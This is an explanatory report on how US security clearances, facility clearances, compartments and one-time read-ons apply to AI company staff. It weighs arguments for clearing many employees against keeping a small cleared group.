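# Security Clearances for AI Company Staff: Delay, Citizenship and Limits on Access

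## How security clearances work, and how a company gets them

A security clearance is a finding by the US government that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Soldiers, intelligence officers and defense contractors' staff have needed clearances for decades. Some employees of AI companies now need them too, because their employers run models on classified networks, test them against classified benchmarks or receive intelligence about spies and hackers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed in June 2026, adds to this demand by requiring the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

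Three documents contain most of the rules. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, governs what officials may classify. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), printed in the Federal Register, governs who may see classified information. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for private companies.

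### Levels and compartments

Officials sort classified information into three levels by the harm they would expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about which of two levels applies, Executive Order 13526 requires the official to choose the lower one. A person eligible for one level is also eligible for the levels below it.

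The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An AI company's unpublished training method therefore does not become classified merely because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which the Department of Energy can classify under the Atomic Energy Act even when it is privately generated. A company that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear bomb could therefore, in principle, produce classified information without having received any.

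The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearance work, lists three clearance levels in its public *FAQs*: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. It treats sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programs as extra protection. "TS/SCI" therefore means Top Secret with access to SCI, though people often write it as if it named a fourth level. SCI is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, and that the Director of National Intelligence keeps inside formal access controls. A special access program puts similar controls around other particularly sensitive information, which may be classified at any of the three levels. Each compartment has its own list of admitted people. A list might have twenty names, while thousands of other people have Top Secret eligibility but no access to that compartment.

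### Eligibility, need to know and access

Under Executive Order 12968, a person must have a favorable government decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. When people say "a clearance", they usually mean eligibility, which is a judgment about the person. Whoever holds the information must judge need to know separately each time someone asks, for that piece of information and the task at hand.

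Suppose an engineer at an AI company holds Top Secret eligibility and is installing her employer's model on a classified network. A colleague on a different contract has a Secret report on how a foreign hacking group breaks into data centers, and she asks to read it out of curiosity. The colleague must refuse because the engineer's assignment does not require the report, even though her eligibility is a level higher than the report requires. The order makes holders of classified information responsible for checking both eligibility and need to know, and for challenging requests that do not look well founded. The colleague should also refuse the company's chief executive, who has the same eligibility but no task that requires the report. If the report belonged to an SCI compartment, the colleague would also have to confirm that the person asking was on the compartment's list.

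A count of cleared staff at a company is therefore only an upper bound on how many of them know any particular secret.

### The company's side

The engineer could not have obtained her eligibility on her own, because DCSA does not accept applications from individuals. Her employer had to enter the system before she could.

The National Industrial Security Program governs how private companies receive and protect the government's classified information. Five agencies supervise the companies in it: the Department of War (still the Department of Defense in the regulation), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises companies for the Department of War and for other agencies that have signed agreements with it.

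A company joins the clearance system by obtaining a facility clearance, which, despite its name, is a finding about the organization. Under the NISPOM, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor it, and the sponsor must have work for which the company needs classified information, even if only to prepare a bid. An AI company therefore cannot be sponsored just because it would find classified threat reports useful. Once sponsored, a company must show that it exists under US law, operates in the United States and has a record of lawful conduct.

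Three of its people must themselves hold eligibility at the level of the facility clearance, and except in unusual cases all three must be US citizens:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations and cannot delegate accountability for them. At many companies this would be the chief executive.
- The facility security officer runs the security program day to day and deals with DCSA.
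- The insider threat program senior official runs the effort to spot employees who might misuse their access. The facility security officer may hold this post as well.

The supervising agency may also require directors, major owners and other executives who can influence the company's management to obtain eligibility, or it may let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board formally resolves that the person will not have access to classified information and does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A founder who cannot obtain a clearance can sometimes stay on in this way, though not as senior management official. A company can also place its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared officers. The agency processes the parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a facility clearance,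 that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

The agency separately reviews the company's foreign interests, which the company discloses on a certificate. It checks whether any of them has power over management that could lead to unauthorized access or harm the performance of a classified contract. That power can come from shares, loans, contracts or dependence on foreign income. Reviewers also consider the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States and the sensitivity of the information involved. If they find foreign ownership, control or influence, the company is ineligible until it has put a remedy in place. For ownership, the usual remedies are stricter when the investor has more power.

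| Foreign investor's position | Remedy that may suffice | Effect on classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution shutting the investor out of classified information, with yearly certification | Work proceeds under the resolution |
| Has a right to a board seat but no control | Security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as outside director | No limits on access |
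| Owns or controls the company | Special security agreement, which leaves the investor a minority voice on the board | Top Secret, SCI and some other categories generally require a further finding that access is in the national interest |
| Owns or controls the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement, in which cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares | No limits on access |

The last row shows that the government's main concern is who controls a company. A foreign investor can own a cleared company outright and collect the profits, as long as Americans approved by the government make the decisions. If an AI company raises very large sums abroad, the terms of its share sales may affect its facility clearance more than the amount it raises.

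A facility clearance does not by itself allow a company to keep classified material on its premises. The agency must separately approve the company's safeguards and authorize any computer system the company will use to process classified information. Staff must handle SCI in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building the government has accredited for the purpose. An ordinary office or server hall does not qualify, so a company without a SCIF has to build one, find space in someone else's or send its staff to a government site. The company's contract imposes the SCI requirements, and under the NISPOM the company must accept them before it can negotiate a place in the program.

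Companies that mainly want warnings about hackers have a narrower option. The Department of Homeland Security shares classified cyber threat information with companies it selects for its critical infrastructure program, and it does much of the work that a facility security officer would otherwise do. Other agencies do not have to accept eligibility under that program as a facility clearance, so an AI company could not rely on it to take on a classified contract for one of them.

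### One engineer, from contract to debriefing

Before the engineer had any eligibility, her employer had won a contract to install its model on the classified network and had its facility clearance.

**Sponsorship.** The company decides that an employee needs classified information for her work on the contract and asks the government to process her for a clearance. The NISPOM limits these requests to the minimum number of people the contract requires and forbids companies to build up a "cache of cleared employees" in case more work arrives. The company may start the process for a new recruit before her first day, once it has made a written offer and she has accepted it in writing.

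**Questionnaire.** She completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that asks for, among other things, ten years of employment history without gaps and details of her relatives. The regulation still names e-QIP, an online system the government has since retired; ExecutiveGov reported that eApp replaced it. The facility security officer inspects her original passport or birth certificate, sends in her fingerprints and reads the form to check that it is complete. The officer may not use her answers for anything else or share them within the company, so her manager should never learn what she wrote about, for example, her debts.

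**Investigation.** DCSA normally conducts the investigation. It handles 95 percent of federal background investigations and serves more than 100 agencies, according to the Department of War's *Help Center Listing*. Top Secret and SCI require a deeper investigation than Confidential and Secret. Investigators use automated record checks where they can and interview people about anything that raises concern. For Top Secret, they also check a spouse or live-in partner, and some agencies add a polygraph. The applicant must consent in writing to let investigators obtain her financial, credit and foreign travel records while she has access and for three years afterward, but they can use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as unexplained wealth. If the early checks are clean, the government may give her an interim clearance while the investigation continues.

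**Adjudication.** A separate part of DCSA, Adjudication and Vetting Services, weighs the investigators' findings against thirteen common guidelines. Only US citizens can receive a clearance, though in rare cases a non-citizen with expertise that the government urgently needs can get a limited access authorization. The adjudicators consider the applicant's whole history, favorable and unfavorable. Executive Order 12968 requires them to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so the government does not have to prove that she is a risk. Her employer has no vote in the decision. If she is denied, she can request a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where she can cross-examine witnesses, and she can appeal an unfavorable decision to an appeal board.

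**Nondisclosure agreement.** A favorable decision makes the employee eligible for access, but she must sign Standard Form 312 in front of a witness before she can get it. This agreement is between her and the United States, not her employer. The facility security officer uploads it to the government's records. If she refuses to sign, the company must deny her access to classified information and report the refusal.

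**Briefing and read-on.** The company briefs her on espionage, insider threats, classification markings and the penalties for disclosure. She can now work with the Secret and Top Secret information that her part of the contract requires. If the model must also summarize intelligence reports held in a compartment, the officials who control the compartment decide whether to admit her. If they agree, she receives a further briefing and signs for that compartment alone, a step called the read-on. She then does that part of the job in a SCIF. A one-time read-on covers a single event or short task, with a debriefing straight afterward.

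**Continuous vetting.** Her eligibility has no expiry date. For as long as she holds it, DCSA keeps her enrolled in automated record checks and has her update the questionnaire every five years. Her employer must report any adverse information it learns about her, though not rumor, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is interested in her. If the government suspends her eligibility, the company must cut off her access immediately.

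**Debriefing.** When she moves to other work or leaves the company, the facility security officer records that her access has ended and the company debriefs her. If she stays with the company and later joins another classified project, she can usually regain access without another investigation, provided that she is still eligible, her last investigation is current and no adverse information has emerged. Other agencies must generally accept her existing eligibility, but the officials in charge of a compartment still decide whom to admit.

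She can also lose access without doing anything wrong. If the contract ends and the company has no other classified work, the agency may terminate the facility clearance. The company must then return or dispose of its classified material and debrief every cleared employee.

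## The case for clearing many more AI company staff

AI companies' models already run on the military's classified networks, and foreign intelligence services are trying to steal the models. In an emergency, the government would also need engineers it does not employ. Supporters of wider clearance argue that someone at the company must see classified information to maintain and protect these models well or to help in an emergency, and that a company with only a handful of cleared staff will do this work slowly or not at all.

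### Models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which reporters obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements allow the military to give the companies test datasets and to brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon, partly in classified settings, on how adversaries use AI, so it needs some cleared staff.

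AI companies moved onto classified networks in 2026. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Nik Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on May 1. Anthropic had refused to go ahead without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers helping the government", who work alongside the customer. It also promises to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended, "in the loop". OpenAI argues that cleared staff help it enforce its limits on military use, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. It quotes the contract's wording on surveillance and weapons, but describes the commitment on cleared staff only in its own words.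 It does not say how many cleared staff there will be, what level of clearance they will hold, or what the researchers may see or stop.

An amendment dated February 27, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. The company may send the engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

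The Intercept described no clause in any of the contracts on how many company staff need clearances or at what level. Such a clause may still exist, because the government redacted much of the paperwork and had not yet released the other companies' papers on classified deployment. The text it did release should also be read with some care. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers a dispute over another OpenAI document, which a government lawyer first confirmed was the signed contract and days later said was not final.

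Regardless of the contract wording, the practical argument for cleared engineers is that uncleared ones may be unable to diagnose faults on a classified network. If a model there starts giving wrong answers about satellite images, an uncleared engineer cannot look at the images, the questions or the answers. She has to rely on what a cleared colleague is allowed to tell her, which may leave out the detail that explains the fault.

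A similar problem arises when a company wants to know how the military uses its model. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Amodei did not know, The Intercept reported. If a company has no cleared staff, the military has nobody there it can tell. A clearance alone would not have been enough, however, because the military would also have had to accept that someone at Anthropic needed to know.

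The number of cleared staff at the leading AI companies is not public, and job advertisements show only that the companies want more. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* advertises a salary of $203,000 to $275,000 for a security officer with an active TS/SCI clearance. The officer would help run classified facilities and manage staff clearances, in a program covering several sites, including San Francisco and Washington. OpenAI evidently expects to have enough cleared staff to need such an officer, but the advertisement doesn't show whether that means 20 people or 500.

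### Intelligence about spies and hackers

An AI company can have a use for classified information even if it has no military customers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that no AI company can handle the foreign intelligence services it faces alone. They estimate that a company spending its own money could defend itself against highly sophisticated attackers within two or three years, but that protection against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and require active help from US national security agencies.

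One of their proposals is for government hackers to attack a company's systems with methods that private testers cannot easily copy, and then explain how to close the gaps. The agencies would want to keep those methods secret, so they could probably explain much more to a cleared security team than to an uncleared one.

Gekker and colleagues warn that a company without suitable vetting cannot bid for classified contracts or receive classified threat intelligence. They propose helping AI companies obtain and maintain facility clearances through DCSA. That would mean writing procedures for processing clearances, building compliance systems, training staff and increasing the number of facility security officers. They also want federal agencies to offer formal sponsorship.

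The expert ranking in the paper gives these proposals less support than its headline suggests. The authors describe drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts, but they did not interview all of them about priorities:

- They invited 30 people to early interviews and held five.
- Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop, where they rated possible projects for importance.
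- Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take.

The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness as average importance divided by the product of average effort and one more than the number of existing efforts. A project therefore scored well if it was important, easy and neglected.

Adapted government background checks scored eleventh for cost-effectiveness but appear tenth in the published list. The list omits a higher-scoring auditing project, which appears among the ten most important projects instead. Participants disagreed more about the importance of background checks than about that of the average project. Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies ranked second for importance among all 68 projects, averaging 46.75 out of 100, compared with 24.2 for background checks.

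The participants also rated "mechanisms for background checks", which could mean much less than a clearance. Specialists added the facility-clearance proposals afterward, when they wrote up each topic partly from their own knowledge. The scores are decent evidence that a small group of experts wanted companies to receive more intelligence, but weak evidence that clearing many employees is the way to deliver it. Gekker and colleagues themselves suggest that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could share some warnings in unclassified form.

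The paper also discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them co-founded it and hold equity. The paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations, including audits and public-private security partnerships, could expand Irregular's market. Irregular researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure does not list background checks or facility clearances among the recommendations that could benefit either company. RAND, the research organization that employs several of the other authors, arranged an independent review and gave the reviewers the full disclosure before they began.

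### Routes for a company without a classified contract

The sponsorship rule is a problem for a company that wants threat briefings but has no classified work. Executive Order 13549, issued in 2010, offers a way around it through a program for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal governments and with private-sector people who help to protect critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security oversees the program, and a federal agency sponsors each person, normally for access no higher than Secret. The sponsoring agency can allow higher access if it decides, case by case, that the person has a demonstrated need.

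This arrangement could suit a head of security who needs to hear about a particular hacking group, but a team of engineers could not rely on it to start work on a Pentagon contract. The company would also need Homeland Security to accept that its staff have a role in protecting critical infrastructure.

A cleared contractor can also sponsor a company that works for it as a subcontractor. Individual employees can sometimes get clearance through a temporary government appointment, and the agency that appoints them then handles the process.

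In June 2026 the White House told the Departments of War and Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. Under *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include threat intelligence and help with vetting personnel, but the memorandum did not create a new way to clear the companies' staff. A company with no sponsor may still receive only what the agencies can declassify or strip of sensitive detail.

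### Help in a crisis

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, argues for clearing people before an emergency. It sets out seven crisis scenarios, including one in which an attacker remotely triggers a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. It also draws on interviews with practitioners in government, industry, academia and nonprofits, and on a review of the laws under which agencies can hire outsiders quickly. It concludes that most of the relevant experts work outside government and that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance can take longer still, so an agency that starts the paperwork when a crisis begins might not get its expert until after the crisis has ended.

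The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A federal office would recruit specialists by skill, get them cleared in advance and bring them together for exercises, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would keep their normal jobs. When the government called them up, they would serve as special government employees, a status for people an agency expects to need for at most 130 days in a year. That status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules and lets outside employers keep paying them.

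Agencies could also keep a company's engineers on retainer, under a contract that pays only for the hours they work. As a precedent, the Institute cites the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which signs contracts for goods and services before any disaster occurs. The Institute also proposes an expedited track that would move specialists who are not already cleared to the front of the queue in an emergency. It also wants more investigators and wider use of interim clearances.

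These plans must comply with the rule that a contractor may not build up a cache of cleared employees. The Institute proposes appointing people or signing the contract first, so that each person has a government role that requires a clearance. The government would then need to keep giving them access, since the Institute notes that a contractor's employee who goes more than 24 months without it needs a new clearance.

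Recruiting staff may be harder than completing the paperwork. Some researchers at frontier AI companies told the Institute they would be less likely to join a program sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. Their employers might also refuse to lend engineers when the companies most needed those engineers themselves. The proposals cover only US citizens.

The White House ordered a reserve seven months later, but its plan is much less specific. In section 5(b) of its memorandum, it gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Members would come from outside government and help with AI national security problems as needed. That overlaps with the Institute's basic idea, but the White House did not mention clearing members in advance, which would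 save time in a crisis. It also did not address members' pay, legal status or protection for their regular jobs. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in an article reprinted by Mondaq, also noted that the memorandum does not explain how the government will create the reserve.

The deadline fell in October 2026, but it required the director only to begin the work. There is no public sign yet of a working reserve with members or a way to join.

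### Cost, leaks and secrecy

The government pays for clearances, including those of contractors' staff. According to the Institute, an agency pays upward of $5,000 for a person's first Top Secret clearance, so clearing a thousand people for the first time would cost at least $5 million. That is little compared with contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies would also have to pay for secure rooms and security officers.

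Investigators' time is probably scarcer than money. If AI specialists go to the front of the queue, other applicants wait longer. The Institute accepts that clearance delays can harm work across the government, but argues that Congress should fund more investigators and that a prolonged AI crisis could cost far more than the clearances. This is a good argument for clearing the people needed in a crisis, but it does not establish that the thousandth clearance would be worth nearly as much as the fiftieth.

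A second objection is that each additional person who holds a secret could leak or sell it. Gekker and colleagues cite earlier RAND research that recommends reducing the number of people with access to sensitive AI systems, which appears to conflict with a plan to clear more of them. The reply is that being eligible for access is different from having it. A company with 500 eligible employees can still put forward only ten for a particular briefing, choosing those who best understand the problem. Gekker and colleagues want companies to apply the need-to-know principle strictly and back it up with technical controls.

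That reply works well for threat briefings, where a few people can often learn the secret and then tell their colleagues what to fix. It works less well for models on classified networks. Engineers who maintain these systems may see much of what passes through them, so a larger team probably does mean more people who know secrets.

Critics of the Pentagon contracts are more concerned about the effect on the companies. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts showed that AI companies and their personnel were "far more closely integrated" into military AI development than outsiders had understood. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, argued that the public deserves to know how the military uses AI and under what constraints.

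More clearances could make it harder for staff to disclose misuse. If a cleared safety researcher saw the military misuse a model, her nondisclosure agreement would bar her from revealing classified details to the public or to an uncleared colleague.

Supporters can answer that the military's work is secret anyway, and that without cleared staff nobody at the company would see misuse. A cleared researcher who saw it could take the problem to a cleared executive with a need to know. OpenAI points out that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. This gives the company some power to act if its executives are willing to lose the business, though the public might learn only that the contract had ended.

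Clearance also brings people with a financial stake in AI companies closer to the officials who buy from those companies and may regulate them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when the government relies on them to report the risks of their own products. The Institute for Law & AI considers corporate influence a legitimate concern and suggests time limits on assignments, reports to Congress, barriers around sensitive information and a ban on policy work. It argues that short, technical assignments leave less room for undue influence than ordinary secondments do.

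The same argument does not cover engineers who work inside the military for the length of a contract. As contractor staff, they are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that bind federal employees. Agencies must still prevent the engineers' employer from using the work to gain an unfair advantage when competing for future contracts.

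## The case for a small cleared group, with one-time read-ons and compartments

Federal rules already favor clearing few people. Under Executive Order 12968, agencies face a limit like the one on contractors and may clear only as many people as their work requires. An agency may not clear a technician merely so that he can walk around a secure building without an escort. Department of Defense (2013) rules for special access programs are stricter, limiting each program to the minimum number of people needed to carry it out and requiring each of them to contribute to it clearly and materially.

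Defenders of a small cleared group want AI companies to work within these rules. They argue that a company needs a few people who know a secret and many more who can act on their instructions. Suppose US intelligence learns that a foreign hacking group can break into a particular model of network switch. If the company's head of security knows this, she can order new switches without telling the technicians who install them where the warning came from.

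A small group is also easier to assemble. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. It warns that investigators might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people a secret government AI project would want to hire. A company that needs 20 cleared people has much more choice than one that needs 500. It can pick the staff who are easiest to clear, though they may not be the ones who understand the problem best.

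### Group size and the risk of a leak

The main argument for a small group is that fewer people can leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of everyone else. The probability that all *n* people keep the secret for a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who know the secret | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance over ten years |
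|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, so the ratios matter more than the percentages. For a group of 500 to be as safe as a group of 20, each member would have to be about 25 times less likely to leak. Better vetting seems unlikely to achieve that.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because colleagues share grievances and computer systems. A dispute over a military contract might push several people to leak in the same month, and a foreign intelligence service that recruits one engineer can ask her which of her colleagues are in debt. If leaks cluster while each person's risk stays at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is lower than the table shows, because more leaks fall in the same years and more years have none. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does,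 a group of 500 is no more likely to have a leak than a group of 20.

Each person's risk may also change with the size of the group. A spy looking for a source among 500 people can choose the most vulnerable one. A would-be leaker also has less reason to fear discovery when investigators have 500 suspects instead of 20. However, a foreign service that learns the names on a short list can concentrate on them. Adding people almost certainly adds some risk, but the 39 percent is only an illustration and not a forecast.

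### A read-on from nomination to debriefing

A one-time read-on lets an agency use an outside expert without keeping her on its access list. Suppose the engineer with Top Secret eligibility is maintaining her company's model on a classified network, and a special access program needs her for two days because the model has started to misread the program's data.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires someone who already has access to a program to nominate each candidate and explain why she needs to know about it. She cannot nominate herself, and her nominator cannot propose her for any part of the program that he cannot see himself. She must be a US citizen, hold a final clearance at the level the program requires, and be enrolled in the government's continuous vetting. Her company's contract must also authorize special access. If she falls short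 on anything except citizenship, the nominator can write a letter arguing that the department needs her anyway. The office in charge of the program rules on the letter, and nobody can ask it to reconsider a refusal.

She then answers a screening questionnaire, unless she has completed one in the past 365 days and nothing reportable has changed. The screening checks her suitability for the program and does not involve a new background investigation. If she answers "yes" to any question, she has to supply details, and security officers consult counterintelligence staff about the risk.

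A trained reviewer checks the nomination package and can recommend a closer look but cannot reject the nominee. Other officials confirm the nominee's need to know, and an access approval authority makes the decision. If the authority denies access, the nominator may try again with a fuller justification.

Once she has approval, she signs an agreement before the briefing, because someone who heard the briefing first could refuse to sign and leave with the secret. The briefing covers what the program most needs to protect and how she must protect it. Only the secretary, the deputy secretary or a person they designate can waive the requirement for an approved request or a signature.

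She does the work in a room the government has approved for the program, where everyone present must have access to whatever they discuss. If the room is inside a SCIF that handles compartments she has not joined, someone must escort her the whole time. While she has access, she must also report private foreign travel, which includes visits to foreign embassies in Washington, 30 days ahead. If she refuses a polygraph, she loses access immediately.

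When the two days are over, a security officer debriefs her. She returns any material, asks any questions, learns what she may put on her résumé and signs to acknowledge the debriefing. If she refuses to sign, the officer reads the debriefing to her in front of a witness and reports the refusal as a security incident, which may affect her clearance.

The debriefing ends her access, but she remains bound by the secrecy agreement unless the government releases her in writing. If she later wants to publish a paper that draws on what she saw, she has to submit it for review first.

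The government must still vet a person before a one-time read-on. Executive Order 12968 allows an agency to grant eligibility for one-time participation in a classified project only if the person has met the usual investigative standards. The agency must name a date or event on which the eligibility expires and give the person access only to information about that project.

Intelligence Community Directive 704 sets the eligibility standards for intelligence compartments. A separate defense manual on SCI covers administration and personnel security; it dates from 2012, but the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still lists it. The sequence for SCI is similar, and the engineer would sign again when she left the compartment.

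### Higher levels and people without clearances

People use "one-time access", "read-in" and "one-day clearance" for arrangements with quite different conditions. ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 8, lists temporary access to classified information, temporary access to a higher level and one-time access as separate items. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets personnel security policy for the whole government. For an AI company, the practical differences are roughly these:

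| Situation | Clearance beforehand | What the person may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleared engineer joins a compartment for one task | Final clearance at the level required | Information about that task | Ends on a set date or event |
| A cleared engineer sees something one level higher | Current clearance, one level too low | Specific items in a written record, excluding SCI | 180 days at most |
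| An uncleared executive attends a briefing | None | Whatever officials decide to disclose there | Depends on special permission |

An engineer with only Secret eligibility might need one Top Secret document to finish an urgent job. Executive Order 12968 lets security officials grant access to it if the need is operational or contractual and they do not expect it to recur. If another agency owns the document, that agency must agree. The National Archives (NARA, 2023) allows similar access to meet a one-time deadline or handle another emergency.

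The Defense Health Agency's *Temporary Access to Classified Material* (2020) shows the work involved when a contractor's employee needs temporary access. The employee sends a request through the government official who oversees the contract, with an unclassified description of the information and a detailed justification. A personnel security officer checks the employee's citizenship and clearance, and a senior administrator decides whether to grant access. The employee must have worked continuously for the department or a cleared contractor for the past 24 months, and part-time staff do not qualify. Access cannot exceed the level of the company's facility clearance.

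If the administrator approves, someone with the right clearance supervises him while he reads, records what he saw and takes the document back each day. If he needs access for more than 45 days, he must apply for the higher clearance in the ordinary way at the same time. He gets no access to classified computer systems except in very limited circumstances, so this route is a poor fit for anyone who has to repair a model running on one.

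The Defense Health Agency tells its staff to use one-time access sparingly, and nobody may use it twice within 12 months. The agency allows contractors to use it, but a course on USALearning, a government training site, describes it as open only to government personnel. An AI company would need to ask the agency involved whether its engineers qualify.

An executive with no clearance can use neither route, and can get an interim clearance only once an investigation is under way. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. Agencies must then keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. A briefing on a hacking campaign might qualify if the hackers threatened a power grid, but a routine update on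 industrial espionage probably would not.

### Briefings for executives

In the best-known precedent, the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of US bank executives in April 2013, according to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2013). Attackers had been disrupting banks' websites for most of a year, and US intelligence officials blamed Iran. Participants went to more than 40 FBI field offices for a classified video conference on, in the words of FBI official Richard McFeely, "who was behind the keyboards". They included both security officers and executives, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013). American Banker's *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings* reports that McFeely told a Senate committee the bureau had contacted executives from 40 banks for classified briefings.

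The FBI reached a whole industry at once without giving anyone a lasting clearance. The benefit to the banks is less clear. McFeely would not discuss what they had heard, and the Reuters report gives no example of a bank that changed its defenses afterward. Knowing the attacker's identity may help a chief executive decide how much to spend on security, but it is less useful to an engineer trying to keep a website online. The briefings may have done more to build trust. McFeely admitted that the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping targeted companies informed, and presented the clearances as part of an effort to change that.

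The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, then called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, similarly used what it called a "24-hour clearance" to let technologists from commercial firms attend a classified event and understand a military problem. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, asked the office several times which rule it was using but got no answer. The site considered a provision that lets battlefield commanders read people in, but doubted that it would apply in Silicon Valley. ODNI was still reviewing Directive 8 at the time, so the office must have relied on something else.

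These examples show that agencies can brief uncleared outsiders when they want to, but such briefings give an AI company little to plan around. A company cannot demand one, and an executive who attends one does not gain a standing clearance and cannot use the briefing to start a classified contract.

The Information reported that top executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Intel routinely visited a secure room at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Officials there gave them top-secret intelligence about threats to their companies' systems from foreign governments, including China, Russia and Iran. The executives and officials also shared information about how hackers had broken into their systems, and the executives answered questions about how they would help in a major cyber war. The account is based on interviews with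 six people who had attended and others who had heard about the meetings from participants.

For executives who attend that often, a standing clearance makes more sense than special permission each time. They might not ordinarily qualify, because no single contract requires them to see classified information, but a separate ODNI policy now lets certain contractor managers with key oversight duties apply for access. This helps the small-group approach because a briefing is of little use if the person who hears it can't order anyone to act.

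The same approach can work when a company has the knowledge and the government needs it. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in two separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The sessions covered new models with advanced hacking abilities and the danger to critical infrastructure. A company can give such a briefing with a handful of cleared specialists, so these sessions are weak evidence that AI companies need hundreds of cleared staff.

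### Lists, quotas and separate compartments

Keeping a group small is harder when the work lasts for years, and it depends partly on whether AI work can be divided so that most people never need the secret. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI labs would not require reading the full weights of the most advanced model directly. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under Nevo's proposal, the strictest protections would apply only to small groups who work with the weights themselves.

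Nevo was talking about companies' own secrets. The government has not classified most of these, and companies can restrict access to weights without clearing anyone. Nevo's point applies only partly to classified work. A researcher who improves a training method never needs to see the military's data, but the engineers who maintain the finished model on a classified network may need to.

Where the work can be divided, agencies have several ways to limit how many people have access. The Department of Defense manual allows the offices that run special access programs to set quotas or to tie access to particular jobs, known as billets. If all 20 of a program's billets are full, another engineer has to wait for someone to leave or persuade officials to add a billet. Security officers and computer administrators count toward the total. A contractor employee who also serves in the program as a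 reserve officer takes up two billets, so that officials can end one kind of access without affecting the other.

Agencies can also divide a single project into sub-compartments under an umbrella level. US intelligence agencies, for example, keep spy operations in one compartment and the resulting reports in another, so an analyst can read what a source said without learning how the agency recruited or met him.

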